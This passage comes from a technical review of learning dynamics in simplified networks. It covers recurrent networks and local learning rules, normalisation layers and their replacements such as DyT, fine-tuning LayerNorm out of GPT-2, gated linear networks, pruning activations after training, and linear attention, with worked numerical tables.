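Backpropagation through time, the ordinary way to train recurrent networks, sends the error back through every earlier step. Many neuroscientists doubt that the brain can do this. *Dynamics and Representation Structure of Local Approximations to Gradient-Based Learning* (Williams, Payeur and Lajoie, 2026) compares backpropagation through time with rules that need less computation, using linear recurrent networks. One-step truncation sends the error back only one step. Random feedback local online learning, or RFLO, replaces the output weights in the error signal with fixed random numbers and the recurrent weights with a constant.

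For aligned modes and long sequences, full backpropagation and one-step truncation have the same stable solutions and the same saddle points, where a and c are both zero. RFLO has no saddle points there, because its update for a uses the random number instead of c and so does not vanish when c is zero. But a solution can be unstable under RFLO if c and the random number have opposite signs. In one simulation with a random number of -0.2, a and c both started at 1, near a good solution, but training took a long detour and ended at a solution where both were negative.

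RFLO also limits what the network can learn. Williams and colleagues prove, without assuming aligned weights, that RFLO changes W_h by a matrix whose rank is at most the number of outputs. In a test with one output and a target with several timescales, the change had rank one under RFLO and a higher rank under full backpropagation. Networks with higher-rank changes tended to perform better.

In these networks, one-step truncation behaves much like full backpropagation even though it cannot trace errors more than one step back, so the aligned tasks evidently do not require this. Williams and colleagues conclude that a theory of how networks assign credit over time cannot assume aligned modes. The energy function also depends on that assumption, so it may leave out part of what makes long sequences difficult.

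### Nonlinear recurrence

In 2020, Schuessler and colleagues found that training adds a low-rank matrix to the recurrent weights of nonlinear networks. They explained this with a linear network whose task depends only on its long-run output. The single eigenvalue in the integration task is an example of such a change, and Bordelon and colleagues' theory describes how it develops.

In later work, Schuessler and colleagues found that the size of the read-out weights determines whether a recurrent network learns in a rich or a lazy way. In the linear networks of Proca and colleagues, however, the starting size of the input and output weights had little effect on how much the kernel moved, while the starting size of the recurrent weights had much more. Proca and colleagues suggest that the read-out effect may require nonlinear units or a different task.

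Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, derived learning equations that cover both cases. They wrote W_h as the product of a column and a row, which together with the read-in and read-out weights make four vectors. In a linear network, four inner products between these vectors determine the output. Learning also depends on six other quantities, including the vectors' lengths, that do not affect the output. They built two networks that gave identical outputs, even with noisy inputs, and trained both on the same task. Only one went through a long plateau. The equations are exact for linear networks. For nonlinear networks with Gaussian-distributed weights, they become exact as the number of units grows.

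The linear network in this study also obeys a conservation law. When Ger and Barak trained it on one task, then another, then the first again, all ten quantities returned to their earlier values. Nonlinear networks more readily keep a trace of their training history.

Bauer and colleagues also extend their theory to nonlinear units. They trained recurrent networks with an erf-like activation to produce a cosine wave over ten steps. The similarities between hidden states at different steps approached the predicted values as network width increased.

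### Long memory makes the loss sharp

The best-known difficulty in training recurrent networks is that gradients vanish or explode. An error signal that travels back k steps through a mode is multiplied by b^k, which shrinks towards zero if b is below 1 and grows without limit if b is above 1. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, showed that a second difficulty, which they call the "curse of memory", remains even when b is below 1 and the network is stable.

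Consider one linear unit, h(t+1) = b h(t) + x(t+1), with independent inputs of variance 1. After many steps, the mean square of its state is 1/(1 - b²). The mean square of the state's derivative with respect to b is

(1 + b²)/(1 - b²)³,

which grows much faster as b approaches 1. Since b acts at every step, a small error in it accumulates over the whole memory.

| b | Weight of an input 100 steps back | Mean square of the state | Mean square sensitivity to b | Sensitivity after rescaling |
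|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00003 | 5.3 | 264 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 50 | 250,000 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 500 | 250 million | 0.50 |

The last column uses two changes from the linear recurrent unit (LRU), which Orvieto and colleagues introduced in 2023. The LRU multiplies the inputs by √(1 - b²), and it trains ν instead of b, where b = exp(-exp(ν)). Equal steps in ν produce ever smaller steps in b as b approaches 1. With both changes, the sensitivity with respect to ν stays near 0.5 if the inputs are independent, but it still grows as b approaches 1 if neighbouring inputs are correlated, as words in a text are.

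The LRU also uses a diagonal W_h, so each unit feeds back only to itself. Zucchet and Orvieto trained an LRU and a fully connected linear network, each with 64 hidden units, to imitate a linear teacher with ten hidden units. The LRU did this much better when the teacher had a long memory, although it had a tenth as many weights. Most of the difference came from making W_h diagonal. This slightly reduces the set of functions that the network can represent, so it must help during training.

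They found that the loss at the solution was equally sharp in fully connected and diagonal networks. But in the diagonal network, the sharpest directions coincide with a few individual weights, so Adam can take small steps for these weights and larger ones for the rest. In the fully connected network, the sharp directions involve many weights, so Adam has to take small steps for almost all weights.

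### Linear recurrence in modern sequence models

The LRU is a deep state-space model, one of a family of language and sequence models that compete with transformers. According to *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026), a linear recurrence updates each layer's state from one time step to the next in these models, and a nonlinear function transforms the layer's output before it reaches the next layer.

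The formulas for the size of the state and its sensitivity are exact for any single linear diagonal layer, given the statistics of its inputs. The theory of learning transfers less easily, because its energy function assumes whitened inputs and fixed correlations with the target. In a stack of layers, the inputs to a layer come from nonlinear layers below it, so they are correlated and change during training. The error signal also passes through nonlinear layers on its way back. A diagonal W_h removes recurrent connections between units, but the input and output matrices can still mix the modes.

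Zucchet and Orvieto tested their formulas on models that predict the next token of a text, measuring signals and gradients before training. Each model had four blocks, each a recurrent layer followed by a nonlinear one. In plain diagonal layers, the gradients grew steeply as memory lengthened, and those of the recurrent weights grew fastest, as the theory predicts. The LRU's rescaling prevented this growth for every parameter except the angles of its complex eigenvalues.

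They also tested the GRU, an older recurrent unit whose nonlinear gates control how much it forgets at each step. The gates play the role of b but vary with the input and the hidden state. The GRU's gradients stayed about the same size at every memory length. Treating the gates as constants caused only small errors in the units that forgot most slowly.

Some newer state-space models, including Mamba, also have gates that depend on the input. For a given sequence, the hidden state still follows a linear equation, but b changes from step to step, so the power b^(T-i) becomes a product of different numbers. This makes the layer similar to a gated linear network. Zucchet and Orvieto say their theory does not strictly apply to Mamba, but they expect the same qualitative behaviour because its recurrence is still diagonal.

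The linear formulas for signal size and sensitivity keep their form in slowly forgetting GRUs at the start of training. The prediction that training makes low-rank changes to the recurrent weights holds qualitatively in nonlinear networks. The conservation law fails with nonlinear recurrence, and noise breaks it even in linear networks. Three predictions have been tested only in linear networks: that networks learn correlations faster when they occur late in the sequence, that tasks dominated by early inputs are unstable, and that learning to integrate ends abruptly. The linear theory applies directly to signals within a layer of a state-space model, but not to how a stack of layers learns.

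## What normalisation layers change

The linear recurrent unit keeps its hidden state at a steady size by multiplying its inputs by a number computed from its weights. Most large networks instead use normalisation layers, which rescale signals based on measurements of the signals themselves. Removing these layers along with the activation functions changes both what a network can compute and how it learns.

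### Two ways to normalise

BatchNorm and LayerNorm share one formula. Each turns a unit's sum h into

γ(h - μ)/σ + β,

where μ is a mean, σ is a standard deviation, and γ and β are numbers that each unit learns. BatchNorm takes μ and σ over the batch, and LayerNorm takes them over the units of a layer, separately for every token in a transformer. RMSNorm, a variant common in language models, skips the mean and divides by the root mean square.

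Suppose a layer has two units, the batch has two examples, γ is 1 and β is 0.

| Example | Sums | After BatchNorm | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3) | (-1, -1) | (-1, 1) |
| B | (5, 11) | (1, 1) | (-1, 1) |

BatchNorm subtracts 3 from the first unit's sums and divides by 2, and subtracts 7 from the second unit's sums and divides by 4. LayerNorm subtracts 2 from example A's sums and divides by 1, and subtracts 8 from example B's sums and divides by 3, which makes the two examples identical.

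At test time, BatchNorm uses fixed averages that it stored during training. With the numbers above, every new example becomes ((h_1 - 3)/2, (h_2 - 7)/4), which is a linear map plus a constant. Engineers can merge this map into the neighbouring weights, so at test time a network with BatchNorm and no activations multiplies the input by one matrix and adds a constant. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, point out that LayerNorm can't be reduced to a fixed map this way, because σ depends on the current token.

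### LayerNorm can replace activations

LayerNorm is nonlinear, since doubling its input leaves its output unchanged, and it can take the place of activation functions. *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* (Ni, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that networks alternating linear layers with LayerNorm, without activation functions, can represent XOR, which no linear network can.

In XOR, the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) belong to one class, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the other. In a simplified version of their construction, a linear layer computes the pair (x_1 - x_2, 1), which is (0, 1) for the first class and (1, 1) or (-1, 1) for the second. Dividing each pair by its length leaves (0, 1) unchanged and turns the others into (0.71, 0.71) and (-0.71, 0.71). The second number is now 1 for the first class and 0.71 for the second, so a final linear layer can separate them. LayerNorm also subtracts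 the mean, but this has no effect if the layer has three units with weights chosen so that their outputs always add up to zero.

Repeating this step can classify any set of examples. A linear layer first places the examples at different points on a line. The next layer puts zero halfway between the leftmost example and the nearest other example with the same label. After normalisation, the second number depends only on the distance from zero, so the two examples land on the same point. Ni and colleagues prove that three units per layer are enough to fit any two-class labelling of m examples, and that the number of layers needed grows at most in proportion to m. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent finds them.

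In trained transformers, LayerNorm is nearly linear for most values. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, plotted its outputs against its inputs in three models, one each for photographs, speech and image generation. In early layers the plot was nearly a straight line. In later layers it was S-shaped like tanh, with about 99% of the values on the nearly straight middle part and the few extreme values squashed. Any single token gives a straight line, because all its values share one mean and one standard deviation. The S-shape appears because tokens with more widely spread values get flatter lines.

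### Weight size and learning speed

Doubling the weights W just before a normalisation layer doubles the weighted sums they produce, but normalisation cancels the change, so the loss stays the same. *On the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (Ali Mehmeti-Göpel, 2024) uses two consequences of this scale invariance to derive how fast normalised layers learn. First, the gradient with respect to W is perpendicular to W, because moving along W does not change the loss. Second, doubling W halves the gradient.

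The size of the weights therefore affects the effective learning rate. If W is twice as long, each step is half as long and turns W by a quarter of the angle. Because the steps are perpendicular to W, each one also makes W longer, so without weight decay the weights of a normalised layer turn more and more slowly.

Ali Mehmeti-Göpel defines the effective learning rate as the length of the gradient divided by the length of W. Let n be the squared length of W, λ the learning rate, and c the length of the gradient when W has length 1. The effective learning rate is then c/n, and each step of gradient descent changes n to

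n + λ²c²/n.

After many steps t, n is about λc√(2t), so c/n is about 1/(λ√(2t)). This doesn't depend on c, so layers with very different gradients end up learning at the same speed. The table gives the effective learning rates of two layers that start with n = 1, for λ = 0.01.

| Steps | Layer with c = 100 | Layer with c = 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 7.0 | 0.99 | 7.1 |
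| 10,000 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 1.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 1.0 |

With λ = 0.1, the two rates become equal after one step. With λ = 1, the first step overshoots, and the layer that was 100 times faster than the other becomes 50 times slower. Warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually at the start of training, avoids this.

The proof that the ratio approaches 1 assumes plain stochastic gradient descent and a constant c. In real training, c shrinks as the network learns, and with momentum the update is no longer exactly perpendicular to W. The result applies only partly to transformers, because their query and key matrices usually have no normalisation directly after them.

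Ali Mehmeti-Göpel also tested a 110-layer normalised convolutional network without skip connections. Its layers learned at extremely different speeds, and it failed to train at any constant learning rate. It trained with a suitable warm-up, or when each layer's effective learning rate was held fixed, but not as well as networks with skip connections. Without normalisation, the layers' speeds are not corrected automatically, so the starting weights or the optimiser must keep them similar.

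### The conserved quantity

In the network abx, a² - b² stays constant because doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged. A normalisation layer between the two weights removes this link. Suppose the first layer has a weight vector w, the inputs are whitened, and the output weight is b. The sum w·x has standard deviation |w|, so with a large batch BatchNorm gives

f(x) = b(w·x)/|w|.

With normalisation, doubling w leaves the loss unchanged even if b stays the same. The gradient for w is perpendicular to w, so gradient flow keeps |w|² constant while b changes. If |w| is 1 and b rises from 0.01 to 1, |w|² - b² falls from about 1 to 0. With finite steps, |w|² grows. *Noether's Learning Dynamics* (2021) makes a related point about a convolutional network with BatchNorm, where rescaling the filters leaves the loss unchanged but changes the learning dynamics.

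The plain conservation law still holds between weights that no normalisation layer separates. In a normalised network without activation functions, for example, γ² + β² - |v|² stays constant for each unit, where v holds the unit's outgoing weights.

The plateau at the start of training changes too. With a single input, (wx)/|w| is either x or -x, so training is plain regression on b and starts at full speed, however small w is. With many inputs, w also has to turn towards the correct weight vector s. If θ is the angle between them, gradient flow gives

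db/dt = |s| cos θ - b, dθ/dt = -|s| b sin θ / |w|².

A random w is nearly perpendicular to s, so learning starts slowly and speeds up. For |w| = 1 and a small b, the early growth rate is 0.62 if |s| = 1 and 1.56 if |s| = 2, so stronger correlations still speed up learning. Small starting weights prolong the slow start in a plain linear network, but with normalisation they shorten it, because a smaller w turns faster.

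### Linear layers with BatchNorm

Some theorists remove the activations but keep BatchNorm. In *Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks*, Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues (2020) studied how a batch of inputs changes as it passes through many random layers. Without normalisation, all the examples' features approach a single line, so the last layer can barely separate the examples. They prove that skip connections do not prevent this if the branches have a fixed strength at every depth.

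BatchNorm prevents the activations from collapsing towards a single direction as depth grows. In layers of N units, at least on the order of √N singular values of the activations stay sizeable at any depth. BatchNorm can strengthen a weak direction because it divides each unit's values by their root mean square. If one unit has the values (1, 0) on two examples and another has (0, 0.1), this makes the two equally strong. It cannot restore a direction that has disappeared completely, so the proof assumes a batch of full rank. The proof also assumes symmetric random weights, weak residual branches and a version of BatchNorm that does not subtract the mean. In simulations with a million layers, the √N pattern also appeared without skip connections.

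The evidence for ReLU networks is experimental. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, networks without BatchNorm learned almost nothing beyond about ten layers. With BatchNorm, training accuracy fell only slightly up to 32 layers. Daneshmand and colleagues also changed the rank directly. Networks with BatchNorm trained badly when their starting weights were chosen to lower the rank. Networks without BatchNorm that were pretrained to raise the rank could learn even when very deep, and sometimes did better than networks with BatchNorm. These tests are good evidence that rank matters in its own right.

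BatchNorm also makes gradients grow exponentially with depth in wide, fully connected networks at the start of training, according to *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019). Changing the weight variance or activation function can't prevent this, although keeping the units nearly linear reduces it. The gradients differ much less between layers after one training step because the layers are scale-invariant. A layer with a huge gradient takes a huge step, which increases the norm of its weights and so shrinks its gradient.

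Meterez, Joudaki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Training Without Depth Limits*, avoided the explosion by replacing Gaussian weights with orthogonal ones in a network with linear activations and simplified BatchNorm. They prove that the features of different examples become perpendicular as depth grows, while the gradients stay below a bound that does not depend on depth. The bound is very loose, allowing the logarithm of the gradient to grow as the fifth power of the width. The theorem also requires the batch to have as many examples as there are units, and the examples to be linearly independent. When a batch contained repeated images, the gradients exploded. Meterez and colleagues' intuitive explanation is that identical examples stay identical through every layer while slightly different ones become perpendicular, which makes the output extremely sensitive to small changes. For some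 nonlinear activations, they avoided the explosion by also adjusting the activation's shape.

Linear layers with normalisation also help set the learning rates of large models. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) derives its learning-rate rule for depth from a network without activations, in which each layer mixes its input with a normalised branch and then normalises the result. The signal cannot grow or shrink at initialisation, so the rule has to come from how the weights change during training.

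### Training without normalisation

*On residual network depth* (2025) describes Fixup and SkipInit, two early methods for training without normalisation, as careful, fixed rescaling of the weights or branches at the start of training. NFNets, a family of convolutional image classifiers from 2021, combined such rescaling with constraints on the weights, heavy data augmentation and adaptive gradient clipping, which limits each gradient relative to the size of the weights it updates. This clipping bounds a quantity much like the effective learning rate, which normalisation would otherwise regulate.

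Zhu and colleagues tested some of these ideas on vision transformers, tuning the learning rate for each method. On ImageNet, the base-size model reached 82.3% accuracy with LayerNorm, 77.2% with Fixup and 74.1% with SkipInit. Controlling the largest singular value of each weight matrix throughout training gave 82.5%. In this comparison, a constraint that lasted throughout training was enough to match LayerNorm, while good starting weights alone were not.

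Zhu and colleagues' own method, Dynamic Tanh (DyT), replaces each normalisation layer with γ tanh(αx) + β, where α is a single learned number per layer. During training, α stayed close to the reciprocal of the standard deviation of the layer's inputs, so it took over part of the rescaling that the normalisation layer had done. Without tuning, DyT reached 82.5% on the same vision transformer. They also trained LLaMA language models with 7 to 70 billion weights on 200 billion tokens, and the final training losses were at most 0.01 higher than with RMSNorm.

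DyT replaces one nonlinear function with another, so it does not make a transformer more linear. When Zhu and colleagues removed the tanh and kept only the scaling, the base-size vision transformer reached 61% accuracy and then diverged. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* that a linear replacement also fails to train, but that one clipped to a fixed range reaches about 82%. Unbounded functions can work if they grow slowly enough. One that grows like a logarithm trained successfully, but x^(2/3) did not. The transformer needs a limit on extreme values here, at least under the usual training settings.

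Chen and colleagues' best function, Derf, uses erf instead of tanh. It reached 82.8% on the same vision transformer and matched LayerNorm's validation loss of 2.94 on GPT-2 Small, where DyT reached 2.97. Models with DyT or Derf fit their training data slightly less closely than models with normalisation, so Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to better generalisation.

The benefit of replacing LayerNorm with DyT depends on the amount of data. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, Verma (2026) trained models like GPT-2 with 64 million weights. With one million tokens, the LayerNorm model memorised the text, and DyT's validation loss was 27.3% lower. With 118 million tokens, DyT's loss was 18.8% higher. In models built like LLaMA, the loss stayed close to its starting value in two of six DyT runs. Verma's runs were short and used fewer than two tokens per weight, whereas Zhu and colleagues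 used about 29 for their smallest LLaMA model, so both sets of results can be right. DyT also worked poorly as a replacement for BatchNorm in classic residual networks.

### Removing LayerNorm from trained models

A transformer trained with LayerNorm can be fine-tuned to work almost as well without it. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) showed this for GPT-2 Small, and Baroni and colleagues extended it to all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the standard deviation σ in each LayerNorm with a fixed average, which makes the layer a linear map plus a constant. Removing every LayerNorm at once broke the model, so they removed one at a time and fine-tuned after each removal. They also added a loss that kept the size of the signals similar across tokens.

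Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, instead faded out all the normalisation layers together. They replaced each one with a weighted average of the normalised signal and the output of a fixed linear map, and smoothly reduced the weight on the normalised signal from 1 to 0 during training. The next table compares losses on held-out web text.

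| GPT-2 size | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Removed one at a time (Baroni and colleagues) | Faded out together (Kanavalau and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.10 | 3.01 | 3.08 | 3.07 |
| Medium | 2.81 | 2.74 | 2.76 | 2.77 |
| Large | 2.66 | 2.62 | 2.64 | 2.62 |
| XL | 2.56 | 2.48 | 2.51 | 2.53 |

The models without LayerNorm beat the originals here only because they had trained further on similar text. A fairer comparison is with models that had the same fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm. The loss of Baroni and colleagues' models is 0.01 to 0.07 higher than the loss of these models. An increase of 0.025 means that the model's typical probability for the correct next token is about 2.5% lower. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap.

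The averages hide rare failures. On The Pile, a more varied collection of text, the XL model without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. A very small number of sequences raised the average, and the median loss was 1.09 without LayerNorm and 1.01 for the original. Baroni and colleagues found that all their models without LayerNorm were overconfident.

Kanavalau and colleagues find that the hidden state tends to keep growing in models without a final normalisation layer, and they trace this related problem to the loss. Cross-entropy falls when a correct prediction becomes more confident. With two classes, outputs of (1, 0) for a correct answer give a loss of 0.31, and outputs of (2, 0) give 0.13. A model can therefore lower its loss by scaling up the hidden state, unless the last layer before the output weights is LayerNorm, in which case doubling the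 hidden state does not change the outputs. An extra loss that holds the hidden state's size near a fixed target largely prevented the growth.

They also trained small transformers, with 1 to 30 million weights, from scratch on children's stories and gradually removed every normalisation layer during training. The validation loss rose by 0.8% to 1.8%. These models still had normalisation early in training, so the result does not contradict the failure of purely linear replacements. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaced all 25 normalisation layers in a modified GPT-2-scale model, and the loss rose by only 0.0087.

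The conservation law for neighbouring layers fails when a normalisation layer separates them, even in a network without activations. BatchNorm's protection against the collapse of features carries over qualitatively to ReLU networks, where the rank also stays high. Gradients grow exponentially under BatchNorm across activations, although the activation changes the rate. Leaving out normalisation is a reasonable approximation for what a trained GPT-2 computes on most text, but a poor one for how transformers learn, since they diverge under the usual settings if purely linear layers replace normalisation from the start of training.

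## Putting activations back, and taking them out of trained networks

Engineers can remove LayerNorm from a trained transformer with little loss in performance, although transformers usually fail to train with purely linear layers in its place. Similarly, a network may need more activation functions to learn than it needs after training. To study this, some researchers add a little nonlinearity to linear networks while keeping the equations solvable, and others remove activations from trained networks and measure how much performance drops.

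### Gates in place of activations

In a gated linear network, the theorist decides in advance which units and connections are on for each training example, instead of having ReLU determine this. The network is linear for any one example, but it can compute a nonlinear function because different examples pass through different weights.

Saxe and colleagues (2022) wrote gradient flow for these networks in terms of paths, which are chains of weight matrices from an input to an output. The gates affect the equations only through the correlations in the data, because the averages for each path include only the examples that open it. Each path therefore learns like a deep linear network with its own dataset.

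With gates, a network can learn XOR, which a linear network cannot. Let x_1 and x_2 each be 1 or -1, let the correct answer y be 1 if they differ and -1 if they agree, and give the network four paths, each open for one example. For the path that handles (1, -1), the average of yx over the dataset, counting the other three examples as zero, is (¼, -¼), a mode of strength 0.35. The path's learned strength follows the usual S-shaped curve and ends at 0.71. Since the input has length 1.41, the output is 1. The other three paths learn the correct answers for their examples in the same way.

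Saxe and colleagues trained ReLU networks from small weights and compared them with this solution. The ReLU networks' loss closely followed the gated network's, and their hidden units fell into four types.

### A race between paths

A task often allows several arrangements of gates. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) adds to XOR a third input, x_3, which equals Δ when the answer is 1 and -Δ when it is -1. For any positive Δ, the linear function x_3/Δ solves the task, so a network could ignore the XOR pattern.

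They compared two gated networks. The first has two paths, each open for the two examples that share an answer. The first two inputs cancel within each pair, which leaves a mode of strength Δ/2. The second network has the four paths described above, and each of its modes has strength √(2 + Δ²)/4. Stronger modes grow faster, so which network learns faster depends on Δ.

| Δ | Strength with two paths | Strength with four paths | Faster network |
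|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.35 | Four paths |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.38 | Four paths |
| 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.41 | Equal |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.43 | Two paths |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | Two paths |

ReLU networks with 128 hidden units followed whichever gated network learned faster. At Δ = 0.5 they learned the XOR solution, although a linear function would have been enough. A ReLU unit can produce the gates for this solution. With weights (1, -1, Δ), its weighted sums on the four examples are 2 + Δ², Δ² - 2, -Δ² and -Δ², so for Δ below 1.41 it is on for only one example.

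Sharing also affects how fast a path learns. Saxe and colleagues studied a network with M groups of inputs and M groups of outputs, where each task is to map one input group to one output group and ignore the rest. For each task, gates turn on the input and output weights of the relevant groups, and all tasks use the same hidden layer. If each input group is trained with K output groups, its input weights serve K tasks, while the hidden weights serve all KM. The hidden weights therefore learn faster, and their singular values end up about √M times as large as those of the input and output weights.

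The same tasks could instead run through separate hidden paths. If all M² tasks are in training and P of them share each hidden path, the input and output weights learn at a rate proportional to √P/M², and the hidden weights at a rate proportional to P/M². For M = 10, full sharing speeds up the input and output weights 10-fold and the hidden weights 100-fold. The most shared path learns fastest and therefore dominates, as the fastest path does when purely linear paths compete.

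The shared path also works for combinations left out of training. With M = 7 and K = 4, the network trained on 28 of the 49 combinations and handled the other 21 correctly. Saxe and colleagues found similar results with 10,000 tasks made from MNIST digits and 1,600 made from CIFAR-10 photographs, where training had to include about 40% of the combinations. When the starting weights were large, the networks fitted the trained combinations but failed on the new ones. The researchers set the gates in all these experiments, so the networks did not have to learn which groups were relevant.

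### Gates that a ReLU network learns

One can copy any ReLU network exactly as a gated network by recording when each unit is on and using that record as the gates. Jarvis and colleagues point out that such a copy is as hard to interpret as the original, so they look for a gated network with few paths that gives the same outputs as the ReLU network throughout training.

Jarvis and colleagues found a gated network that reproduced a ReLU network's loss and outputs on a task with eight items and three contexts. The input specifies an item and a context, and the network has to list the item's properties. Some properties apply in every context and others in only one, so the task needs a nonlinear network. The ReLU network had no hidden units dedicated to a single context. The matching gated network had four paths. One was open for every example, and each of the other three was open in two of the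 three contexts. When Jarvis and colleagues gave each context its own path instead, the gated network learned more slowly and no longer matched the ReLU network.

They also prove that no other arrangement of gates gives the same loss curve, apart from trivial changes such as reordering units. Removing an input feature or an output from a dataset cannot strengthen its strongest mode, so paths that use all the features learn fastest. The last step of the proof compares the two remaining arrangements by simulation. With four and five contexts, the best-matching network again had one path that was always open, and each of the other paths was closed in just one context.

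The exact solutions assume that the weights align with the modes, that the correlation matrices of the different paths share the same directions, and that the gates stay fixed. In this task, the gates were fixed from the start of training. In a ReLU network with two hidden layers, the first layer was on for every example and so acted as a linear layer. The second supplied the gates, again with one common path and three paths that were each open in two contexts. Over 100 runs, the timing of the drops in loss varied between runs in both the ReLU and the gated networks, because the weights aligned with the modes at different times. Typical runs of the two networks still agreed closely.

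Finding the gates is the main practical difficulty. Jarvis and colleagues recorded which hidden units were on at many points in several training runs, then clustered the records. Using four clusters recovered the right paths. The method requires training the ReLU network first, so it explains learning afterwards instead of predicting it. XOR with a third input is a better test of prediction, because one can calculate the winner of the race from the data once the candidate gates are known.

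### Replacing activations after training

Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff (2023), in *Nonlinear Advantage*, instead removed activations from normally trained ReLU networks. They replaced each ReLU with a function that multiplies negative inputs by an adjustable slope α, with a separate α for each channel. The function is ReLU at α = 0 and the identity at α = 1. They continued training with a penalty proportional to the sum of |1 - α|^0.5, which pushes slopes towards 1, and fixed a channel as linear once its slope passed 0.99.

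To test whether the remaining activations were also enough for training, they copied the pattern of linear and nonlinear channels into networks with new random weights and trained them. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for a 56-layer image classifier.

| Dataset | Skip connections | Original network | Activations removed after training | Same pattern, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
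| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 92.7 | 89.2 | 89.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 84.8 | 81.3 | 81.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 69.9 | 68.3 | 66.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 56.7 | 54.8 | 45.3 |

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten and is much harder than CIFAR-10, the networks that lost their activations after training did better than those trained from scratch with the same pattern. Without skip connections, the gap was 9.5 points. On CIFAR-10 there was no clear difference. In his later thesis, Ali Mehmeti-Göpel describes the advantage as consistent, but the CIFAR-10 results do not support this.

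Removing most activations makes a network much shallower in effect. The average path length measures this effective depth as the average number of nonlinear channels a signal passes through on its way to the output. In a chain of three layers where half the channels are nonlinear, it is 1.5. The 56-layer network with skip connections reached 90.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an average path length of 2.7, and 67.6% on CIFAR-100 with 3.1. The measure somewhat understates the networks' effective depth because it gives a skip connection the same weight as the layers it bypasses.

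The loss of accuracy was larger on ImageNet. Ali Mehmeti-Göpel reports just over 61% accuracy for a 50-layer network with an average path length below 3.5, whereas the standard version reaches about 76%.

At a fixed penalty strength, the number of nonlinear channels left in each layer was about the same for networks of very different widths, and the average path length was about the same for networks of different depths. Paths were longer for harder datasets. In networks without skip connections, the remaining activations formed a block in the middle of the network, and many other layers became entirely linear. Neighbouring linear layers can then be combined into one matrix, as in a deep linear network.

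### Activations needed to learn and to compute

On CIFAR-100, the extracted network and the one trained from scratch had the same nonlinear channels, so they could represent the same functions, and the difference in accuracy must come from training. Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff tested this by making about 80% of the channels linear at different stages of training. Final accuracy was higher the later they did this, especially on harder datasets. Most of the difference arose in the first 15 epochs. They saw a similar pattern in a small transformer trained to translate German into English.

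Their explanation is that extra activations help gradient descent find good weights early in training, and that a trained network uses only some of them. This agrees with the results on two-layer ReLU networks, where a student with a few more units than its teacher rarely ended at a bad minimum. However, the extracted network also had an extra training phase, in which its activations were removed. That phase may explain part of the 1.5-point gap on CIFAR-100, but probably not the 9.5-point one.

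More nonlinearity at the start does not always help. In other experiments in his thesis, Ali Mehmeti-Göpel trained networks whose activations all had the same slope for negative inputs. Very deep networks without skip connections had trouble training with slopes near 0, as in ReLU, but trained about equally well with any slope above 0.3. Hard tasks may therefore benefit from many nonlinear units, even if each is only weakly nonlinear.

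Evidence about a finished network is weak evidence about its training. Even if the final function needs few activations, training may have depended on many more, so the equations for linear networks need not describe that training.

### Attention without softmax

An attention layer in a transformer lets each token collect information from other tokens, weighted by their similarity to it. The softmax function turns the similarities into positive weights that add up to 1. Linear attention leaves out the softmax and uses the similarities directly as weights.

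Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2023), in *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)*, studied such layers without feed-forward blocks, the small fully connected networks that normally follow attention. Each input sequence contains 20 example pairs (x_i, y_i), where y_i = w·x_i for a w that changes from sequence to sequence. The model has to predict the answer for one more input x. With suitable weights, a single layer outputs

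(1/n) Σ y_i (x_i·x),

where n is the number of example pairs. This is the prediction of linear regression after one step of gradient descent from zero weights, with a learning rate of 1. Despite its name, linear attention is not a linear network, because the layer multiplies three copies of its input together. Doubling every number in the sequence makes the layer's contribution eight times as large.

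Large transformers train much better with Adam than with stochastic gradient descent, while image classifiers usually show little difference. Ahn and colleagues found the same gap in a model with three linear attention layers and five-dimensional inputs, and it widened with more layers. The model's gradient estimates also had occasional very large errors, as those of large transformers do. The ratio of the largest to the median curvature of the loss was about 1.6 to 9.6 times as high along the path of stochastic gradient descent as along Adam's. Earlier measurements on full transformers had found it 1.4 to 3.5 times as high.

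The model is small enough for controlled experiments. Ahn and colleagues made very large input values more or less common, which changed how often large gradient errors occurred. Adam's relative advantage stayed about the same, so those errors are probably not the only cause of that advantage.

Softmax and feed-forward blocks are not necessary for the gap in these results, but the results do not identify its cause in language models. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory for the gap and that linear regression may miss important features of language. The task also suits linear attention, since one linear head does as well on it as two softmax heads.

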